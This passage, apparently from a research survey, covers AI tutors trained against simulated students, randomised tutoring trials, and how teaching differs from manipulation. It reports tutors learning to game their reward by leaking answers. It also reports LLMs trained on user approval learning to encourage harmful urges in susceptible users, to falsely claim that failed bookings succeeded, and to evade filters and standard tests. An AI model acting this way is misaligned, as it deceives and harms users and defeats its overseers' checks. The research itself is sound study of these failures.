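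$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{ped}})$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for bad teaching. Suppose that a student who hears the answer always gets the problem right afterwards, and that one who hears only hints gets it right half the time. Stating the answer then earns $1 - \lambda$, and hinting earns 0.5. With no penalty, stating the answer is twice as good. With $\lambda = 0.75$ it earns 0.25, and hinting is better.

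One round of training works like this:

1. The program draws one of 10,000 problems. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues kept only problems that Llama 3.1 8B solves by itself between 1 and 60 per cent of the time.
2. The tutor and the student hold eight separate conversations about it, each of at most 16 messages. Chance decides who begins.
3. Each conversation $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ from the formula above.
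4. The program compares each reward with the average $\bar r$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the eight: $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/\sigma$.
5. It adjusts the tutor so that the words it used in conversations with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, and those in conversations with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The student's words do not count.

Suppose the tutor states the answer in four of the eight conversations and hints in the other four. With $\lambda = 0.75$, each answer-giving conversation has a reward of 0.25 and each hinting one has a reward of 0.5. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.125, so every word of the answer-giving conversations gets −1 and every word of the hinting ones +1. With $\lambda = 0$ the signs reverse, so the tutor learns to give answers away.

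All the tutor's words in a conversation share one score, so giving away the answer in the fifteenth message also lowers the score for a good question in the third. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes assigning credit across many turns as a problem for the field.

The table gives results on 500 new problems. A judge from another model family checked whether the tutor had leaked the answer, and a scoring model not used in training rated the quality of the teaching.

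| Tutor | Rise in the student's success (percentage points) | Conversations that leak the answer | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Trained to imitate approved conversations | 8.9 | 36.0% | −0.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
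| Reinforcement learning, $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o with a tutoring prompt | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a commercial tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

With $\lambda = 0.75$, the student gained more than twice as much as with the untrained tutor, and leaks fell by almost two thirds. The results don't change smoothly with $\lambda$, so small differences between the rows may be due to chance. LearnLM rarely leaks, but its students barely improve. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that it withholds help even from students who need it.

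These gains fall short of what a teacher should aim for, because the student model answers the same problem immediately after discussing it, with the whole conversation still available to it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning requires a later test of whether students can transfer what they learned, and that they have not tried the tutor on real students.

The tutor also seems to have improved more at guiding students than at diagnosing their mistakes. On a separate benchmark, a scoring model rated the guidance of the tutor trained with $\lambda = 1.25$ above that of human teachers in 57 per cent of comparisons, up from 37 per cent before training. The tutor's score for locating the student's mistake did not improve (0.39 before training and 0.35 after, where 1 is perfect).

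### Can a capable model stay ignorant?

A pupil who works out 182 − 125 as 63 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. An explanation of borrowing may correct this, but a reminder to line up the columns probably won't, because the pupil lined them up correctly.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated students make this distinction. They told seven language models to play a student who had given a certain wrong answer, then gave one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different but plausible one, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. If $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of simulated students who switch to the correct answer in each case, the selective flip score is

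$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

A student who responds only to the right explanation scores close to 1, and one who responds equally to everything scores 0. The table shows four of the models on arithmetic problems.

| Simulated student | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
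| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

The models dropped their mistake after almost any correction. In one case, the feedback addressed a misconception the simulated student did not have, but the student still corrected itself, using a fact about absolute values that was in the targeted feedback and not in the feedback it received. Do and colleagues conclude that the models solve the problem again from their own knowledge. Models that were better at finding the answer without guidance tended to have lower selective flip scores, which makes them worse simulated students by this measure.

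The prompt gave the models only the wrong answer and left them to guess the misconception behind it, so a further test required them to first explain how they had reached the answer. Several gave a coherent explanation that matched the misconception, then abandoned it as soon as they received the feedback.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues partly avoided the problem by choosing questions that their student model usually gets wrong. Its ignorance was then mostly genuine. But the gaps in a language model's knowledge need not be where a child's are, and other work suggests that models go wrong differently from learners:

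- **Ability.** Strong models outperform average students unless someone holds them back, and prompts that weaken them do not reliably produce the mistakes learners make, according to the research that *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reviews.
- **Kinds of error.** *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which GPT-4's programming bugs had an implausible distribution. They became realistic once the prompt listed common student errors and how often each occurs.
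- **Language.** Teachers who had tutored simulated students found that all of them used complex language, whatever their supposed level, and that they showed little emotional response, as *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) recounts.

Researchers can measure the first of these gaps with item response theory, the statistics behind many school tests. In its simplest form, a test-taker of ability $a$ solves an item of difficulty $d$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(a-d)})$. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) uses such a model to place language models on the same scale as pupils in each school year, and to check whether a prompt such as "you are in year four" moves them to the right place. But matching ability isn't enough for tutoring. A model and a pupil may both get half the subtraction problems right, but if the pupil fails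 exactly those that need borrowing and the model fails at random, only the pupil has a specific misunderstanding that a tutor can address.

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such errors to the lack of an explicit learner state. A language model has nothing like the mastery estimates of knowledge tracing to keep its replies consistent, so the designer has to specify what the simulated learner can and cannot access and how instruction should change it.

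### What a tutor learns from an easy student

A tutor in training can exploit a weak student model in at least two ways, the simpler of which is to let the student copy the answer. The tutor trained without a penalty leaked the answer in nine out of ten conversations, because the student could then copy it from the transcript. Tutors trained with a low penalty gave the answer away less directly, for example by asking "2+3=?" when the only remaining step was to add 2 and 3. The penalty can prevent this only if the judge recognises each form it takes.

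A tutor can also skip the diagnosis, and a judge that checks only for leaks and helpfulness may not detect this. Suppose a tutor identifies the right misconception in 60 per cent of conversations and a wrong one in the rest. With GPT-OSS 120B as the student, the success rate is 0.96 after a right diagnosis and 0.94 after a wrong one, which gives $0.6 \times 0.96 + 0.4 \times 0.94 = 0.952$ overall. Perfect diagnosis would raise this to 0.96, a gain of only 0.008. For a pupil who corrects the mistake with probability 0.7 after the right explanation and 0.2 after any other comment, perfect diagnosis would raise the success rate from 0.50 to 0.70, so the incentive to diagnose is 25 times as large.

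With the easy student, a tutor that only says "that's not right, try again" still reaches 0.93. This effect would explain why Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor got no better at locating mistakes, though they did not look for it. Like the block-pushing plan, skipping the diagnosis works only on one kind of learner.

### Students that resist, and students with a record

Do and colleagues tried to remove the weakness through training. They had GPT-4o mini write example replies in which a student accepts targeted feedback and otherwise pushes back, keeps the same answer or is confused, and fine-tuned two small models on them. The selective flip score of Qwen3 4B rose by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.25 on a second set with finer distinctions between misconceptions. Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.45 and 0.09. Reinforcement learning with a reward proportional to the score usually raised it a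 little further. Much of the improvement carried over when they trained on one set of problems and tested on the other.

The score assumes that a faithful student never recovers after being told only that the answer is wrong. Real pupils sometimes do, for instance when the mistake was a slip. Do and colleagues compare their models with this rule, not with recorded reactions of pupils, so a simulated student that scores 1 might recover less often than any real pupil. A tutor trained on such a student would explain at length mistakes that a pupil could have corrected alone.

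*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates individual students using records of real learners in chess, English writing and mathematics. There was little data on each learner, with about 150 training records for each of the 15 maths students and only 73 for each of the 15 English learners. Yang and colleagues therefore trained one base model per subject on the pooled records of 100 or 200 other learners, then specialised a copy for each individual. They measured fidelity, which is how closely the simulator's answers match the person's, and responsiveness, which is how often the simulator moves to the correct answer after a tutor's guidance.

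| Simulator of chess players | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted to play the student | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Maia2, which predicts human moves from skill level | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |

A fidelity of 0.51 means that the simulator picks the player's actual move about half the time. This is considerably better than prompting, and the improvement comes from data about the individual. The responsiveness of 0.91 is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues define success as reaching the move that a chess engine recommends, whatever the player would have done after hearing the advice. A simulator that corrected its mistake after any comment at all would also score well. The measure shows that the simulated player can be taught, but this player may be much easier to teach than the person it imitates.

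Yang and colleagues then used a StudentSim player as the reward for training a chess tutor. Expert players rated this tutor as more accurate, better at guiding and more personal than both the same tutor without reinforcement learning and one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. Yang and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. The experts judged the tutor's advice, but no one measured whether learners improved. *PEARL* (2026) aims to simulate students more faithfully for training tutors that teach by asking questions. Its simulator separates what the student knows from how the student decides to respond, so that the designer can control each.

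### Trials with pupils and students

Only tests with human learners can show whether a tutor teaches people. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that learners' success during a session can hide misconceptions, dependence and a failure to transfer what they learned.

Three randomised trials tested learners after the teaching had ended. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues worked with pupils learning mathematics at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Kestin, Miller and colleagues taught physics at Harvard University (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, 2025). *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a Python course in ten high schools in Taipei.

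| Trial | Participants | Duration | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 pupils | Four 90-minute sessions | Plain GPT-4 chat, a guarded GPT-4 tutor, or notes and textbook | Exam without AI: 17% lower after plain chat, no difference after the guarded tutor |
| *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* | 194 students | Two lessons | AI tutor or an active-learning class | Average test score of 4.4 after the tutor and 3.6 after the class |
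| *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* | 1,047 pupils | Five months | Personalised or fixed order of problems, with the same chatbot | Exam without devices: 0.15 standard deviations higher with the personalised order |

#### A guarded tutor in Turkey

In each session in Turkey, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. The guarded chatbot's prompt included the solution to each problem, the mistakes teachers expected, and an instruction to give hints without the answer.

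During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with only their notes, and pupils with the guarded tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the guarded tutor did no measurably better than those who had used only notes, and those who had used the plain chatbot did worse. Judged by an assistant's objective, which is performance during practice, the guarded tutor would have ranked first and notes last.

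The plain chatbot gave the right answer to the practice problems only 51 per cent of the time, so Bastani and colleagues asked whether it had done harm by misleading pupils. Its logical errors lowered practice scores sharply but had no significant effect on the matching exam questions. On problems where it made no errors, pupils did much better in practice but no better in the exam. Pupils' most common message to the chatbot was "What is the answer?" They seem to have copied instead of practising, and they could still do that with a model that is always right.

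Pupils who had used the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor wrongly believed they had done better in the exam. A tutor trained on its users' approval would have received a misleading signal from both groups.

#### A physics lesson at Harvard

The Harvard result is more favourable. Each student had one lesson with the AI tutor and one in class, on different topics. On average, students learned significantly more with the tutor, and in less time. Harvard Gazette (2024) gives the two average scores from the preprint and notes that both groups had the same level of knowledge beforehand. The class was a demanding comparison, because students worked on problems with their peers and got feedback from the lecturer. According to KQED, the tutor used the same activities and feedback notes, and was instructed to let students try before it revealed an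 answer.

The two trials are compatible because they tested different uses of a chatbot. In Turkey, students used it to practise a topic a teacher had already taught, while at Harvard it delivered the lesson and let each student set their own pace. The Harvard gain may come from individual pacing as much as from the content of the model's responses. That trial also covered only two lessons, which is too few to tell whether students would keep learning more once the novelty wore off.

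#### Personalised problems in Taipei

All pupils in the Taipei trial had the same course material and the same chatbot. One group received practice problems in a fixed order. For the other group, an algorithm chose each problem by treating the pupil's knowledge as the hidden state of a POMDP, which it inferred partly from the pupil's conversations with the chatbot. The trial therefore isolates the value of planning with a learner model, which comparing pupils with and without a chatbot cannot do.

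The gain of 0.15 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. One of the researchers told Knowledge at Wharton that by some estimates this equals six to nine months of learning, but that the conversion is imprecise. Pupils took the exam without devices at the end of a long course, so it matches the teacher's objective better than the outcomes measured in the other two trials.

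It is less clear why the algorithm worked. According to The Hechinger Report, pupils with personalised problems practised for about an hour per module, and the other group for half an hour or less. Suitable problems may have kept pupils practising longer without teaching them more per minute. This is still a benefit for a school, but a fixed sequence with twice the practice time might have achieved as much. Pupils who were new to Python gained more, while those with experience did just as well with the fixed order, perhaps because there was less useful information about them for the algorithm to learn.

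#### Which of these tutors used a learner model?

The trials in Turkey and at Harvard tested prompted chatbots. Teachers had put information about typical mistakes in the prompts, but no program estimated what each student knew or planned how to change it. In Taipei, a learner model chose the problems, but the chatbot that discussed them still relied on its prompt. An even larger trial in Turkey, reported by FutureEd, followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils, but it studied teachers' own use of AI rather than a tutor.

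None of these trials included a tutor whose dialogue was trained by reinforcement learning with a simulated student, so the methods of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues have no results with human learners yet. A direct test would give one group of pupils the trained tutor and another the same language model with a careful prompt instead of that training, then examine both groups without help some weeks later. The Turkish trial suggests adding a third group with only a textbook, since the guarded tutor's apparent benefit disappeared when its pupils' exam results were compared with those of such a group.

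## Teaching, influence and manipulation

A tutor that skips the diagnosis exploits a weakness in its simulated student. Real students have weaknesses too, because their skills, confidence and tastes all respond to what a tutor does. An agent that models how people change can plan to change them, and whether the plan is good for them depends on the agent's reward.

Suppose a pupil wants to do well in a maths exam and can solve 40 per cent of exam-level problems alone. Over a term, an AI tutor can improve the pupil's skill. It can also lower the pupil's ambitions by praising easy work until the pupil stops trying hard problems, or encourage dependence by taking over whenever the pupil hesitates. The table gives invented end-of-term success rates for four measures that a designer might use as the tutor's reward.

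| Reward for the tutor | Improve skill | Lower ambitions | Encourage dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on problems the pupil chooses, with the tutor | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Success on problems the pupil chooses, alone | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Success on exam problems, with the tutor | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Success on exam problems, alone | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

If the pupil chooses the problems, the tutor gets the most reward by lowering the pupil's ambitions, because a pupil who attempts only easy problems nearly always succeeds. If the designer fixes the problems but the tutor can still help, the tutor gets the most reward by encouraging dependence. Teaching is the tutor's best strategy only when the pupil works alone on problems that the tutor cannot influence. The value of independence in the coaching game of Wang and colleagues meets both conditions, since it assumes that the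 coach has left and the task reward stays the same, whereas a reward for the pupil's approval meets neither.

However, fixing the problems has a drawback. If the pupil discovers a love of music during the year and decides that a bare pass in maths is enough, the tutor will work against that decision, because a sincere change of mind lowers its reward just as poor teaching would.

### Which preferences should count?

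Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what an AI system should optimise when its own actions can change what a person wants. They extend the Markov decision process to a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

$$\langle \mathcal{S},\ \Theta,\ \mathcal{A},\ \mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a),\ \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

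Here $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, meaning any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect how they judge events. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The AI's action can change $\theta$ as well as the physical state $s$, so it can change how the person judges that action. To define a best policy, the designer must first decide which cognitive state's reward function to use at each step.

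In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. One exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his old self as soon as the exposure stops. His two selves value the AI's actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 whether it is judged by Bob's initial, current or final preferences, because his preferences never change. Showing him theories at every step earns $-300$ if all the steps are judged by his initial preferences, $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$ if each step is judged by his preferences at the time, and $300$ if all the steps are judged by his final preferences. An AI system that optimises for his current or final preferences will therefore convert him, although he objected at the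 start.

Using Bob's initial preferences gives a better result here but fails in other cases. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer records his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet even though it would not make him happy. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him until he becomes a poet, and continues to encourage him even though he now dislikes the life.

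In another case, a news reader enjoys a clickbait headline but then loses trust in the recommendations. In the last case, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. The table shows the best policy under seven objectives, with Bob starting as his old self and Diana starting tired. The news reader's column covers one or two steps.

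| Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Current preferences at each step | Convert | Leave alone | Clickbait at the last step only | Nudge |
| Final preferences | Convert | Encourage until the last step | News | Nudge |
| Current preferences, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
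| Preferences the person would have had without the AI | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Current preferences, with any influence on them forbidden | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
| All possible preferences, each with a veto | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |

An eighth objective lets the designer choose which set of preferences to treat as correct. It works if the designer chooses well, but it includes no method for choosing.

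The objective in the last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, which they call ParetoUD. It allows a policy $\pi$ only if every cognitive state that the person could reach would judge it at least as good as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{inaction}}\Bigl[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Bigr] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

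Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other policy can beat for some cognitive states without doing worse for others. This protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from ever nudging Diana. A tutor under the same rule could not prompt a discouraged pupil who would rather give up, even if the pupil would be grateful within ten minutes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings only inaction would pass, and that beneficial influence may be the entire purpose of an educational assistant.

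No rule based only on rewards and transition probabilities can distinguish Bob's example from Diana's, because the numbers in both are the same. An AI that follows such a rule will either convert Bob or never nudge Diana. To separate the two cases, somebody has to judge whether exercise and conspiracy theories are good for people.

Changing the system's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. Converting Bob is worthwhile for the system only from the third step, since over two steps it yields a reward of 0, compared with 20 for inaction. A short horizon would therefore protect him, but it also favours clickbait, which reduces trust only later. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in problems with one irreversible change of preferences, a system that maximises current satisfaction will cause the change if its horizon is long enough and the person's long-run average reward can be higher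 after the change than without it. The tutor that lowers ambitions fits this description, and it gains more from doing so in a longer course.

They apply the same analysis to the cooking game from the section on training with unfamiliar partners. Suppose a cook prefers delivering soup to handling onions, and each task becomes more enjoyable with practice. Every soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a cook who likes onions has more to enjoy. Two robots with different objectives would both interfere with the cook, although their designers did not ask for this. A robot that maximises the cook's current satisfaction would block the plates until the cook gives in and fetches onions. A robot that serves the cook's initial preferences would keep the cook away from onions, in case the cook comes to like them.

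All these examples are small, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every reward function and how it changes. If the problem has no clean solution even with this knowledge, better data about people won't provide one. But the model leaves out people's explicit preferences about being influenced. Bob's old self might accept a change of mind that came from reading good arguments but reject the same change if a machine engineered it, and $R_\theta$ can't directly represent the difference.

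### Learning to mislead susceptible users

Carroll and colleagues compare reinforcement learning from human feedback to the objective that uses final preferences, because annotators judge a reply after it has affected them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when users are the judges. They began with Llama 3 8B, a small language model its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies on a scale of 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the model to produce more of the first kind and fewer of the second.

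The conversations began from about 128,000 different situations in four settings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all of them.

| Setting | Why approval was misleading | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like chats | The user wanted support for a harmful urge, such as gambling | To encourage the urge |
| Help with bookings | The booking tool had failed, and the user couldn't see this | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
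| Advice on a risky choice | Users who made the harmful choice were happier in the short term | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | The user liked agreement | To agree with extreme views |

In the therapy-like chats, Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users prefer sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent remained susceptible to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving the others appropriate advice.

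An example with invented ratings shows how a model that maximises its expected rating can learn to treat susceptible users differently, even if they are a small minority. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while other users rate them 2 and 8. Encouragement then has the higher expected rating only if the user is susceptible with a probability above 0.6. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible and the model has no clues about which ones, its best policy is to give everybody sound advice. But a clue that is 100 times as common among susceptible users as among others raises the probability to $2/(2 + 0.98) \approx 0.67$, so the model gets a higher expected rating by encouraging anyone who shows it.

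The clue can be unrelated to gullibility. In one version, the two kinds of user differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the user's description said they were easily led. Williams and colleagues suggest that a label such as "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful at first. In another version, half the users were susceptible, but their opening messages did not reveal which ones. The model used the conversation itself to distinguish them, and behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

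The two main remedies worked only partly:

- **Adding safety data.** Up to 75 per cent of the training data came from standard collections of safe and unsafe replies. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy-like chats, but it did improve the model's scores on tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering the training data.** Another language model, GPT-4o mini, removed conversations that it considered harmful. This often reduced the harm, although none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to put users off instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed this, even though its instructions said that hiding errors from the user was deceptive.

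Standard tests did not reliably detect the behaviour, even when these remedies were not used. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on the flattery and toxicity tests than it had before training, because the tests did not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

No real users took part, and some settings were artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed, and harmful choices were designed to make users happier. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would. Williams and colleagues also trained with conversations of only one or two turns because longer ones made training unstable, so the models had little opportunity to make long-term plans. They found similar behaviour in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues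 in which training on real annotators' judgements led models to mislead the people judging them.

### Where teaching ends

A good tutor also changes what people believe and want, so a designer needs a way to distinguish teaching from manipulation. Philosophers still debate which preference changes are legitimate. There are four natural criteria, but each handles at least one case poorly.

Consent is the most familiar test for telling teaching from manipulation. Someone who signs up for driving lessons has agreed to let an instructor change them, whereas Bob, in an example by Carroll and colleagues, never agreed to become a conspiracy theorist. But Diana refuses her trainer's nudge when it would do her good, though she welcomes it afterwards, so a trainer that respects her refusal can never help her. People also give conflicting instructions. In another of the examples, Alice asks her assistant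 to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget all that and order fast food, so the assistant has to break one of her instructions.

A second criterion, truthfulness, does not reliably distinguish teaching from manipulation. Mirsky and colleagues point out that selective disclosure can change someone's decisions even when every disclosed fact is true. A tutor could lower a pupil's ambitions using only accurate stories about people who did badly in maths and lived happily. Misleading behaviour can also help people. Tian and colleagues built a robot arm that exaggerated its drift so that people would notice it, which helped them control the arm.

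A person's endorsement afterwards is an unreliable test for manipulation, because successful manipulation often includes the victim's approval. The stronger the influence, the less reliable the test. Diana is glad that the trainer nudged her, but Bob the conspiracy theorist is also glad that he was influenced. Suppose Alice's assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly content, although she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

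The ability to act alone is the criterion closest to the teacher's objective, and it rules out the tutor that encourages dependence, but it doesn't restrict how the teacher produces that ability. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two by himself, as he originally wanted, but he is anxious and disappointed that he isn't drinking three. Even ParetoUD, which recommended inaction for Bob, Derek and Diana, recommends frightening Charlie.

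A useful fifth check is whether a plan would still work on a student who understood exactly what the teacher was doing, which is the test for teaching plans from the section on what an AI teacher shows. A pupil who knew why the tutor praised easy work would stop trusting the praise, while Diana could know everything about her trainer and still benefit from a nudge. This check also has exceptions, because a gambler may understand perfectly how a slot machine keeps people playing and still keep playing.

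The criteria also give different results for the tutor that lowers the pupil's ambitions. This tutor fails on consent, since the pupil asked for help with an exam, but passes on endorsement, and even on the pupil's ability to act alone if the pupil picks the problems. A designer who relied on the pupil's satisfaction and independence, which are both easy to measure, would miss the problem.

### Rewarding what a person can bring about

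Another approach avoids the question of which preferences to serve. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)}\; I(A;\, S' \mid s)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the person's action $A$ and the resulting state $S'$, or how many bits of uncertainty about the result disappear once we know the action. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose actions. Suppose a driver can pick any of four destinations and always gets there. Their empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If a fear of motorways limits them to two of the destinations, it is 1 bit, and if the car goes to a random destination whatever they pick, it is 0. An assistant that maximises the driver's empowerment helps without knowing where they want to go.

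*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, only one of whom has a key. That agent has more empowerment, even if it stays in its room. Recent assistants use approximations of a related quantity, effective empowerment, which takes the mutual information for the person's actual pattern of actions instead of the maximum. Strictly speaking, a key increases effective empowerment only if its owner sometimes uses it.

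*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to an assistant that completes a programmer's code. Writing predictable text gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant writes that text and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. To create training examples from recorded human text, the method takes the longest continuation whose combined probability, according to a language model, stays above a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.40, the first three have a combined probability of 0.94 and all four have 0.38. With a threshold of 0.9, the assistant learns to write three words and stop. Under certain assumptions, this procedure estimates an upper limit on the empowerment the programmer gives up. The method doesn't require approval ratings or guesses about what the programmer wants to build.

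For a learner, though, the predictable part may be what they need to practise. A beginner whose assistant writes every loop has more time for design but may never learn to write a loop. The same problem arises with the driver, who has 2 bits of empowerment in a car that drives itself anywhere and perhaps none without it. Rewarding empowerment, like rewarding success in the maths exam, encourages teaching only if the designer measures it without the machine's help.

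Maximising empowerment is also wrong for people who want fewer options. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her future requests, but an assistant that maximises her options would have to turn this request down. Maximising Bob's options would do little to protect him, because a conspiracy theorist has as many options as anyone else.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* raises the further objection that helping one person can disempower someone else. For example, an assistant might give one person more options by clearing boxes out of their way, but reduce another person's options by stacking the boxes in front of their door. The paper measures such losses as drops in empowerment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that combines many people's power fairly, across the population and over time. Empowerment removes the need to infer a person's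 goal, but to calculate this version, the AI system still needs a model of how people behave given their goals. That model can include people's limited rationality and what they expect others to do.

### Do explicit human models make systems safer?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for explicit models. In an assistance game, the machine's reward depends on the person's hidden goal and not on feedback, so deceiving the person earns nothing. The booking assistant got a thumbs up for falsely reporting success, but in an assistance game the false report would earn no reward, because the user still has no ticket. The machine also has a reason to ask questions when it is unsure. This argument is sound within the model, where the person's goal never changes and the main danger is inferring it wrongly. The model does not protect someone like Bob, whose goal can change.

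The opposing argument is that a model of someone's mind can also be used to exploit them. Mirsky and colleagues note that reasoning about other people's beliefs supports deception as well as cooperation. In the tray simulations by Tian and colleagues, only the robot that modelled how the person learns got them to give up the full tray, which shows how much influence the model added. The change was helpful, but the same planner would have steered the person towards whichever tray earned it the most reward.

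A system can still learn to manipulate people without an explicit model of them. The language models of Williams and colleagues learned which users to mislead from ratings and a few details about each user, without being given a theory of who was susceptible. Using ratings from paid annotators is safer in one respect, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its reply. For this kind of manipulation, the reward and the personal information available to the system matter more than whether it has an explicit human model.

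Carroll and colleagues argue that failing to model influence does more harm than good. Anyone who wants to influence people can already do so by rewarding a system for the result. Avoiding unwanted influence is harder and requires predicting how the person would have developed without the system. With an explicit model, a designer can compute that prediction, compare it with how the person would develop under the system's plan, and reject the plan before it affects anyone. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, could find the problem in their models only by inspecting conversations like those in training.

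This advantage exists only if the model covers the right changes. The simulator that trained Wang and colleagues' drone coach represents only skill. The coach can't plan to lower a learner's ambitions, because nothing in its training would reward that. But the simulator also won't show whether the coach's behaviour discourages learners as a side effect. A designer could instead use two models, one of skill for the planner and a broader one, including ambition and trust, for testing the finished plan. The planner would then have less to exploit, and the test could still detect unintended changes.

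On balance, the argument for explicit models of how people change is stronger, provided that the machine can't increase its reward by changing the person's standards. If the reward is for approval or time spent, a better model of the person mainly makes the manipulation more precise. The evidence is thin, since it comes from small worked examples and simulated people. None of these studies trains two systems on the same reward, one with an explicit model and one without, and compares their effects on real users.
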